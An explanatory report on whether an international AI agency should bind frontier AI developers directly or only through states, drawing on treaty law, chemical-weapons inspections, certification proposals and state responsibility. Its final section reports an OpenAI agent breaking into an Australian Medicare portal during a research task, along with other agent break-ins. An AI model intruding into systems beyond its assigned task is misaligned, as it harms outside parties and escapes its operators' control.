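# Should an international AI agency regulate companies directly, or only states?

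## What an international agency can require of a company

An international AI agency would be a body, created by governments, that sets or checks rules for advanced AI across borders. Politicians and researchers have proposed several versions, but as of December 2026 no agency with such powers exists. International law works mostly through treaties, which bind states, but a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Under state-mediated regulation, the agency would write rules for states and rely on each state to bind the companies under its authority. Under direct regulation, it would impose duties, inspections or penalties on the companies itself. Most serious proposals combine the two.

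### Who builds frontier models

A frontier developer is a company or other organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. At the end of 2026 there are few of them, and nearly all are in the United States or China. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The senior signatories Fortune (2026) singled out came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. The first three are American, and Google DeepMind has its head office in London and an American owner. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as the other major player, and the leading Chinese developers include Moonshot and Alibaba. Most other UN members have no frontier developer to regulate.

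Companies, not the US government, develop American frontier models, though people often talk as if countries did. At a G7 lunch with technology executives in June 2026, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke of "frontier models developed by the US" (The National, 2026). The US government has authority over those companies and decides how far to use it.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. They probably would have, but the government that steps in is normally the one that licenses the factory, and Norway has no such licensing power over Anthropic. The heads of the AI companies look mainly to Washington. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and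 Dario Amodei of Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation by July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, all three want independent testing and a body led by the United States.

### What a treaty can do, and to whom

A treaty is a written agreement, usually between states, that is binding under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the basic rules. A treaty binds only those states that have consented to it. They must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their own national law as an excuse for not doing so.

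Governments often consent to a treaty in two steps, signing it first and ratifying it later, in many countries only after a vote in parliament. The US constitution requires two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, which may partly explain why American policy has drifted towards non-binding agreements. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new AI bodies, lists that drift among its reasons for caution about founding any new organisation.

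States found most international organisations by treaty, and an organisation has the powers its members gave it, plus any others it needs to do its job. In 1996 the International Court of Justice refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons, because the organisation's mandate covered the weapons' health effects but not whether a state could lawfully use them. An AI agency's mandate could limit it in the same way. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Jianyun Huang proposes a treaty body for civilian AI only. Such a body would have no authority over military uses, even if a commercial lab had trained the model.

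Within their mandates, international organisations publish standards, collect reports from members, inspect places that members have agreed to open, and sometimes settle disputes or suspend a member's vote. Very few can issue orders. One that can is the UN Security Council, which held a ministerial meeting on frontier AI risk on 23 September 2026 (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). But its orders bind member states, and the United States and China can each veto them.

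A company owes its legal existence to some state's law, and normally it can neither join a treaty nor break one. The textbook case concerns an oil concession that Iran signed with the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1933, after a quarrel that Britain had taken to the League of Nations. Iran nationalised the industry in 1951. Britain sued at the International Court of Justice, arguing that the concession was a treaty between the two governments as well as a contract with the company. In 1952 the Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, because the concession was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

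A deal between an AI agency and a company such as OpenAI might likewise be a valid contract, which arbitrators could enforce, but it would not be a treaty. A signed political pledge is weaker still. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed one in November, the Paris Call for AI Safety of France's president, Emmanuel Macron (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). In a diplomatic statement the same month, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), governments acknowledged that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

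States can agree by treaty to let an international agency impose duties directly on companies, much as they have agreed in investment treaties that foreign companies may take governments to arbitration. The agency's authority would come only from the states that join. If the United States stayed out, the agency would have no authority over a training run in Texas, but it might have some over the sale of the resulting model in Germany, because Germany could delegate some of its own. Even an agency that fines companies must first get that power from governments, so the choice between regulating companies and regulating states is less stark than it sounds.

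### Four models

The simplest arrangement is a treaty that puts duties only on states. Each state then passes an implementing law, which turns the treaty's duties into duties for people and companies, and the agency deals only with governments. The "red lines" campaign proposes something close to this. Gizmodo quotes its supporters' call for a global agreement with three parts: a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms", and an independent body "established by the Parties" to oversee implementation. The parties would be states, and the campaign leaves the details to them, so verification could still involve visits to laboratories.

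Huang cites civil aviation as evidence that duties on states can work with very little institutional machinery. A state that departs from a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization need only notify the organisation of the difference, and Huang credits the resulting visibility among peers with near-universal adoption. Visibility is probably part of the explanation, but states may also refuse to recognise the certificates of foreign aircraft and crews that fall below the minimum standards. Airlines that could be kept from landing abroad therefore have a strong reason to care about those standards. An AI treaty that required notification but did not allow a similar penalty might be much less effective.

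A treaty can also leave the duties with states and send the agency's inspectors into company premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, works this way. Its inspectors may enter a privately owned plant, verify the design and take environmental samples, but they are checking whether the state has kept its promises. Huang, taking up a Chinese proposal of July 2025, would model a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on the IAEA. States would begin with a framework convention and add protocols as they agreed on more, including one to set up a Frontier Model Evaluation Facility. If such an agency had the IAEA's powers, an inspector who found an undeclared training run in a data centre would report the country where the data centre stood, and what happened to the company would depend on that country's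 government.

Under direct regulation, the company itself owes the duty and is penalized for breaching it. The European Union already regulates AI companies this way. Its AI Act puts duties on firms that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters, and lets the European Commission fine them. The EU is unusual among international bodies, though, because its 27 members have given it the power to make law, and it has courts in which a company can challenge a fine. No worldwide equivalent exists for AI. Huang also wants binding standards and enforcement, but does not say whether a developer or only its government would be held responsible for breaking them.

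Finally, companies can sit inside the organisation, either as observers, who may attend and usually speak, or as members with a vote. At the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, industry members work with state representatives in study groups that draft technical recommendations, which gain legal force when governments write them into national rules. Huang proposes an advisory council in which technology developers, affected communities and member states have an equal voice. The idea is adapted from the International Labour Organization, where employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments. Membership lets companies help write the rules but doesn't determine who has to obey them, so an agency could give companies seats and still choose any of the other arrangements for its duties and inspections.

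### The Call for Control of September 2026

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the most prominent recent appeal for an agency, does not specify which of these models the agency should follow. Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the one-page, non-binding text on 21 September 2026, and the Finnish president's office published it. That week, 128 of 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

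The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations for common standards, shared reporting of serious safety incidents, and access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for countries in every region. Their most tentative request is that UN member states build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

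Twenty-two leaders signed the text at its launch: the president and prime minister of Finland, von der Leyen for the European Commission, and one leader each from Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Canada and Australia. It stayed open for more signatures, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later.

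The missing signatories matter more. According to Stanciuc, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India have not signed. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, and Google DeepMind has its head office in the United Kingdom. The countries' reasons seem to differ. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker his own global agreement during the UK's coming G20 presidency. In November his government promised to work more closely with Norway on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's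 *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Even if all six had signed, it would still be unclear whom the new institution was meant to check. The Call's phrase "enable verification" doesn't specify who or what would be verified, and the only actors the institution is expressly meant to deal with are the states it would convene. In the Finnish announcement *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), Stubb describes international bodies setting standards and monitoring their verification, which suggests that someone else would do the verifying. Stanciuc's news report goes further than either, describing the new body as verifying compliance. The Call could be read as a plan to inspect states as the IAEA does, to inspect developers, or to supervise the independent evaluators mentioned in its first request, and this vagueness probably made it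 easier to sign.

In their first request, the leaders ask companies for "mandatory" testing, but a company cannot make testing legally mandatory for itself, because it can drop its own policy at any time. Someone with authority over the company has to impose the test, and the Call does not specify who.

### Three tests

Whichever model an agency follows, each of its rules can be judged by whether the duty falls on the actor who can comply, whether someone can enforce it, and who is accountable for the rule.

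If a treaty bans the release of untested models, only the developer can run the tests or hold back the release. A duty on a state binds the developer if that state has authority over the company and passes a law that uses it. Norway could ratify the ban and keep untested models off the Norwegian market, but labs in California could still train them and sell them elsewhere. On this first question, placing the duty directly on the developer is a short cut, provided that a state with authority over the developer has joined the treaty.

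Enforcement requires the information to detect that a company has skipped a test and the leverage to penalise it. International bodies generally have no police or bailiffs, so they depend on states to close a data centre, seize assets or bar a product from sale. The US government has plenty of leverage over American labs, but it has no obligation to use that leverage for an agency it has not joined.

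Designers of international agencies easily forget accountability. An agency can write bad rules, and its inspectors can leak trade secrets or get the facts wrong. When a national law is bad, a company can usually sue, and in a democracy voters can remove the government that passed it. Both remedies are weaker at the international level. Only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice, and international organisations usually have immunity in national courts, so a company that the agency wrongly fined might have nowhere to sue unless the treaty had set up a court. If developers have votes in the agency and the rules turn out weak, the public cannot vote out the companies' delegates.

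## National laws that pass treaty duties on to companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can open private factories to foreign inspectors even though it binds only states and companies' duties come from national law. It has been in force since 1997, has 193 member states, and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Some of the ingredients also go into inks, pesticides and plastics, so a ban on weapons alone would have left a gap. Governments therefore told the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, to check the civilian chemical industry as well.

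### From the treaty to the factory gate

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. The member must back this ban with criminal penalties and apply it to its own citizens abroad. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW on the government's behalf.

Companies then report to their government, and what they report depends on which of the treaty's three lists, or schedules, covers the chemical. Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Plants that make ordinary organic chemicals above a certain tonnage must report too, because someone could convert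 their equipment. The national authority uses the companies' figures to prepare the state's declaration and sends it to The Hague. The authority is the only official institution entitled to share information with the inspectorate, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The OPCW (2026) reported that three states had missed the deadline for declaring their planned Schedule 1 activities for 2026.

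The OPCW's staff, not the government, choose which declared plants to visit. They pick Schedule 3 plants and ordinary chemical plants at random, but weight the selection to spread visits across regions and to account for what they know about each site. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year, and countries with few declared plants have a lower cap. The OPCW gives the government at least 120 hours' notice.

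Government escorts meet the inspectors on arrival and stay with them. At an ordinary chemical plant, the team normally has 24 hours to tour the production units, look at records and question staff with an official present. The inspectors check that the plant matches the declaration and, above all, that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. If they want a sample, plant staff usually draw it, and the team analyses it on site where possible.

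Chemical companies worry about revealing their recipes, so the treaty limits inspectors to what they need to know. Under this arrangement, called managed access, the government can negotiate the inspectors' route through the plant, cover equipment and have computers logged off, but it must then make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way. An AI agency would need something similar, since a frontier developer's training methods may be worth more than any chemical recipe.

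After the visit, the inspectors discuss their preliminary findings with officials and the plant's managers, and within ten days they send the government a final report. The government can add comments before the report goes to the head of the OPCW. The report covers only facts relevant to whether the state is complying with the treaty. If there is a problem, the OPCW raises it with the government, and only the government can fine the company or prosecute its staff.

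In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It inspected ordinary chemical plants 130 times, Schedule 2 sites 49 times, Schedule 1 sites 11 times and Schedule 3 sites 10 times. It planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would restore the yearly target members set in 2014, before the pandemic interrupted it. But the Director-General warned in March 2026 that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing even the 2026 plan. Members had also paid so late in 2025 that by October the OPCW had used up its reserve fund, which covers at most about five weeks of work.

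National laws are also incomplete. By November 2025, 131 members had comprehensive implementing laws, and 62 had partial laws or none. That is a poor record after 28 years, though it probably matters less for inspections than it sounds, since many of the 62 are likely to have little chemical industry. In a country without complete laws, a company that ignores its government's request for data may be breaking no law. The state, not the company, is then in breach of the treaty and may have to answer for any harm that follows. With AI, which countries had complete laws would matter much more than how many did. If the United States or China passed none, good laws in a hundred other countries would not make up for it.

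This arrangement also depends on an honest government. Syria, under Bashar al-Assad, gave the OPCW an inaccurate and incomplete declaration when it joined in 2013, and inspectors are still finding undeclared sites. The government that replaced Assad's in December 2024 has been far more cooperative, but inspectors still have little control over what happens between visits. The OPCW had advised the Syrian national authority to leave 75 undeclared cylinders, possibly chemical weapons, where they were at a military base near Aleppo. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectorate also cannot open a case by itself. The OPCW's Director-General told members that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative on alleged chemical attacks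 in Sudan.

### How the United States lets inspectors in

The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. The act makes it a federal crime for anyone to develop, possess or use a chemical weapon, requires companies to keep records and file reports, and makes it unlawful to obstruct an inspection. The Commerce Department collects declarations from commercial plants and escorts the inspectors who visit them.

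The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so the government first asks a company to consent to an inspection. If the company refuses, officials must get a warrant from a judge. For a routine inspection, they need only an administrative warrant, which they can get by showing that the treaty covers the plant and that the inspectorate chose it fairly, without having to show that anyone there has done something wrong. For a challenge inspection, which one member state demands because it suspects another of cheating, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how American judges would apply the probable cause test to one.

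Two other clauses are hard to reconcile with the treaty. One lets the president refuse any inspection he determines may threaten national security, although the convention gives its members no general right to refuse routine inspections. The other prohibits sending samples that inspectors collect in the United States out of the country for analysis, although the convention allows the OPCW to send samples to approved laboratories abroad. A presidential refusal could therefore be legal under US law and still breach the convention.

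No president is publicly known to have refused an inspection. If an AI law also let presidents refuse inspections, they would be much more tempted to do so, because frontier AI models have much more to do with American military power than most industrial chemicals do. A president could find a plausible security reason to refuse almost any visit to a leading lab.

The Act lets a company sue the US government in an American court if OPCW inspectors take its property or wrongfully harm its business. This partly makes up for the immunity of international organisations. An AI treaty could have every member accept the same liability for the agency's inspectors, which might cost governments little and would give developers one less reason to resist.

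Federal prosecutors also used the Act to charge Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, with using a chemical weapon. After learning that her husband was the father of her friend's unborn child, Bond spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox or doorknob on at least 24 occasions. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that Congress had not made it clear enough that the Act covered a local assault of the kind that state authorities normally prosecute. The other three thought that the Act did cover what Bond had done, but that Congress had no power to extend it that far.

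The majority in *Bond* left in place *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 ruling that Congress can pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even on a subject it could not otherwise regulate. For frontier AI, *Bond* probably matters more for how Congress drafts a law than for whether it can pass one. Training a very expensive model and selling access to it across the country is interstate commerce, which Congress can regulate without any treaty. A law broad enough to cover a student training a small model at home would be harder to defend in court.

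### Certifying governments, not companies

OPCW inspectors enter chemical plants themselves, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave site inspections to national regulators. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, in practice countries and their regulators. The organization would set minimum standards and examine whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The standards might require national licences for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of training), any company that trains large models, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 AI chips.

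The OPCW can do little more than encourage and assist the 62 members whose laws are incomplete. Under certification, such countries would lose trade, because participating states would ban imports of products that relied on AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and would stop exporting specialised chips to that country. Participating states could also make adopting these bans a condition of their own certificates. International enforcement usually fails because punishing a violator is costly and each government would rather leave it to another. If the bans were already in national law, governments would need political will to stop enforcing them.

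The main reason for keeping the organisation out of the labs is secrecy. An inspector may have to learn how a developer trained a frontier system to judge whether it is safe, and Trager and colleagues think an international body examining the most advanced firms would probably spread that knowledge. A national regulator already has to be trusted with some of it. National regulators could also respond faster than an organisation that had to refer violations to the UN Security Council, and each country could choose how to meet the standards. For countries that cannot afford a capable regulator, the organisation could monitor companies at the government's request, while the government kept the power to punish them.

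The paper describes several weaknesses in its proposal. The great powers' interests align less in AI than in aviation and nuclear power, and some might use the organisation to find out what their rivals' labs can do. If an important market left, others might follow until the trade bans collapsed. The organisation would also need some of the secrets it was designed not to hold. As training methods improve, developers can do more with the same number of operations, so the organisation might set the wrong threshold if it did not know the latest methods. A government could recommend a new threshold without explaining the technical reasons, but other governments would have to trust the recommendation.

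A bigger problem may be that the threat of withdrawing certification is weakest against the countries that matter most. Barring AI products from a small exporter is easy. If the organisation withdrew the United States' certificate, its other members would have to cut off American chatbots and every product built with American AI, which now includes much of the world's software. Many would probably find a reason not to. Certification also doesn't restrain a regulator that shields its country's companies, unless the organisation can see enough evidence from inside those companies to notice.

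### Who may enter a data centre

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards for national regimes and also monitor individual projects, including companies and large clusters of chips. Only countries whose regimes it had certified could import the most advanced chips. Belfield takes this idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept safeguards. Advanced chips become outdated within a few years, so a country could not escape the rule for long by stockpiling them.

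Entry to data centres is the last of Belfield's five stages. The agency would begin with documents, comparing what companies had promised with what national testers found. Then it would check chips remotely, using cryptographic methods that do not reveal what is being computed. Inspectors would come last and visit only the largest sites, where they might check only a random selection of chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Belfield is cautious because the American pharmaceutical industry, afraid for its trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty, and because the International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections. If an AI agency took as long, the industry would have changed greatly by the time inspections began.

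The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, expects superhuman AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some developers had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could begin only after inspectors representing the United States and China, both present at the site, had approved them in writing. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous verification. Inspectors could not take data away, and the most sensitive facilities could rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign inspectors.

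Even this draft leaves the duties with states. Each government would have to stop companies in its jurisdiction from breaking the limits and set up a domestic agency with power to punish prohibited research. The institute cites the 1998 American Act as a precedent for restricting private industry this way. The treaty's technical body could order a pause in a training run, but the draft doesn't specify whether that order would bind the company or only its government.

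The two plans differ most over how much they trust the host state. Belfield's inspectors would arrive late and see little, and because he expects the agency to consist of US allies without China, they might never visit a Chinese data centre. The institute's inspectors would be present all the time at declared sites. Its draft is weaker on undeclared sites, because the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres. A call for a challenge inspection requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be those two countries. Once an inspection was called, the state would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it, which is a much better rule for catching a powerful state that cheats. The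 institute relies instead on spying by both countries and on whistleblowers.

Constant access has drawbacks. In a shorter version for a 2026 conference, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, and that the agreement would impose costs on industry and give up the American lead in AI. They also accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Certification might well be enough if the danger is a careless company under a government that wants to control it. Syria's record suggests that certification would not be enough if the government itself were hiding the project.

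### What current laws would have to add

To carry out an AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country would have to make developers declare large training runs, let foreign inspectors enter their sites, allow officials to pass company secrets to the international agency, and punish companies that refused to comply. The European Union's laws come closest to meeting these requirements. Its AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model through its interface or source code, but the Act gives it no express right to enter the data centre where the developer trained it. Officials may share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, and the EU would have to extend that permission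 to the agency. It would also have to deal with military systems, which the Act excludes, and models that a company trains in Europe but never releases, which the Act may not cover.

The United States would have to add much more. When Belfield wrote in 2024, an executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, which supports Article VII's requirement for criminal legislation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it does not require them to admit outside testers. California also cannot join a treaty or represent the country in an agency. Federal law apparently does not require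 independent testing either, since the heads of the leading labs were calling for it in 2026. Congress would have to create nearly the whole chain, from declarations to warrants, and decide whether the president should again have the power to refuse.

China already supervises its AI companies closely, but mostly for other purposes. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms, and officials can demand information about training data. The rules do not cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China, and they do not limit the size of a training run. The Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an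 AI agency's inspectors would count as such a body, so an implementing law would have to settle the question. China does allow some foreign inspections. In the months before March 2026, the OPCW carried out seven inspections of chemical weapons that Japan had abandoned in China.

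## When a state answers for harm done by a private developer

A country that has joined no AI treaty, or has never passed the laws its treaty requires, may still be responsible under general international law when one of its companies harms people abroad. Under the rules of attribution, the company's conduct can count as the state's own. Under due diligence, the state is responsible only for its own failure to take reasonable care. Due diligence is more likely to matter for AI because governments seldom direct what frontier developers do from day to day, but it is much vaguer than attribution.

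### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

The usual statement of the attribution rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat most of them as binding custom. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

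Article 4 covers the organs of the state, such as ministries, courts, armed forces and local authorities. Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. If a government authorised a company to license AI models, the company would act for the state when it issued a licence but not when it sold software. Article 8 covers people or companies who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

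The International Court of Justice has read the control test narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because Nicaragua had not proved that American officials controlled the specific operations. By that standard, subsidies, government contracts or even state ownership would not be enough to make a developer's conduct the state's, but a ministry's order to break into a foreign network would be. In GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), European and Chinese lawyers list much the same grounds for attribution, but they differ on how to apply them in cyberspace, where attackers can hide behind proxies.

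Iran became responsible in two ways after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court of Justice held that the militants were not acting for Iran at first, but that Iran had broken the law by failing to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, the occupation became Iran's own act. A government that merely defended its AI company after an accident probably would not be adopting the company's conduct as its own, since the International Law Commission distinguishes adopting conduct from approving of it.

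### How courts built the duty of care

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The arbitrators held in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. They also wrote operating rules for the smelter, with emission limits that varied by season and weather, and made Canada responsible for making the company follow them. An AI agency would need little more than these powers, but Canada had agreed by treaty to give them to the arbitrators.

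In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mine explosions that damaged two British warships in its waters and killed more than 40 sailors. The Court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A state may not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The Court added that control of the territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that a victim state may rely on inference because it can rarely gather evidence there. A country harmed by a foreign AI company would probably also need to rely on inference, because the company's logs would be abroad.

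The Court applied the duty to private industry in *Pulp Mills* (2010), which concerned a Finnish company's mill on the Uruguayan bank of a river shared with Argentina. The Court held that a state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and monitor public and private operators. If a project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must also have its environmental impact assessed first. Argentina failed to prove that the mill had polluted the river, but Uruguay still lost on one point because it had authorised the work without properly notifying Argentina.

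The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave the fullest account of the standard in a 2011 advisory opinion (a non-binding answer to a legal question) about states that sponsor companies to explore the deep seabed. A sponsoring state must use adequate means and do its utmost to make the company comply, but it does not have to guarantee the result. It must have laws and enforce them, and a contract with the company is not enough. The required care increases with the risk, and measures that were once sufficient can become insufficient as knowledge improves. If the state does everything required and the company still causes damage, the state owes nothing, and the victims may go uncompensated if the company cannot pay.

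In July 2025 the International Court of Justice extended this reasoning to a harm caused by millions of emitters. Its advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (United Nations, 2025), treats private emissions as a matter of due diligence. The Court's example of a breach, reproduced in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, is a state's failure to take the legislative and regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. Harro van Asselt, in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), found the Court rather restrained about business but thought the opinion still had important implications for companies. The example is useful for AI because the breach is the failure to regulate, so a claimant would not have to show that the government had any part in a particular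 accident.

### What the United States owed Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out a task on its own over many steps) broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though apparently no patient records. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach after 54 days and told the Australian government 30 days later. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

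The intrusion cannot be attributed to the United States. OpenAI is not an organ of the US government and was not exercising governmental authority. Cory Alpert writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the intrusion, and Washington has not since adopted it as its own.

Due diligence is harder to dismiss, but it is not clear that the duty binds states in cyberspace. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) notes that UN members have accepted it as part of a voluntary framework for state conduct online. Several governments, including the United States, have been reluctant to call it law. Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) see it as a promising way to hold states accountable when nobody can prove who was behind an attack, and argue that a patchwork of existing duties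 already requires states to prevent harm online. If they are right, Australia would still have to show that the United States knew enough, could have acted and did not take reasonable measures.

Australia's case is weakest on knowledge. OpenAI had not noticed the breach in June, so federal officials can hardly have known of it. A claimant might argue that knowing about a general risk is enough. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. But even the general risk was less visible in June than it is now. OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, but OpenAI did not disclose either incident until outside researchers found it, according to MIT Technology Review reporting summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). OpenAI disclosed in July that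 its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The United States could not plead ignorance of the risk if the same thing happened today. It would also matter whether OpenAI told any American agency about the portal before it told Australia, since Albania lost partly because it had failed to warn the ships.

Capacity is easy to show. The United States has jurisdiction over OpenAI, plenty of technical expertise and a legislature that can regulate interstate commerce.

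The United States had only weak measures in place. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents, which in broad terms means more than 50 deaths or injuries, $1 billion in damage, or deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. MIT Technology Review concluded that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose its agents' break-ins. A federal state cannot excuse itself by blaming its constituent states, so the United States would be responsible for this gap. However, reasonable care is proportionate to the likely harm, and the duty to prevent harm across borders generally concerns significant harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor, which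 the United States could cite to argue that the harm was not significant.

Australia would also have to show a causal link between the missing law and the break-in. A law requiring a company to report incidents within three days of discovery would have spared Australia most of the 30-day wait but would not have kept the agent out. A requirement to monitor agents in real time, or to restrict their internet access during internal runs, might have kept it out. A state can breach its duty without owing compensation. In the 2007 case, the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbian action would have averted it. The climate opinion is more favorable to claimants when a harm has many causes. The law firm Hausfeld, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, reads it as holding that a state is not excused from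 making reparation merely because other causes contributed to the harm.

If Australia won, it could ask the United States to end the breach, promise not to repeat it and pay for the damage. Investigating the intrusion and repairing the portal probably cost little by the standards of international claims. The promise would be worth more than the payment if it led to an American law requiring developers to contain their agents and promptly report break-ins to the affected government.

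On the known facts, Australia would probably lose a case against its ally, and it has given no sign of wanting to bring one. It has turned to its own law instead. In November the government announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching security duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The offence would hold companies to much the same test that due diligence sets for states.

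### A government body runs the test

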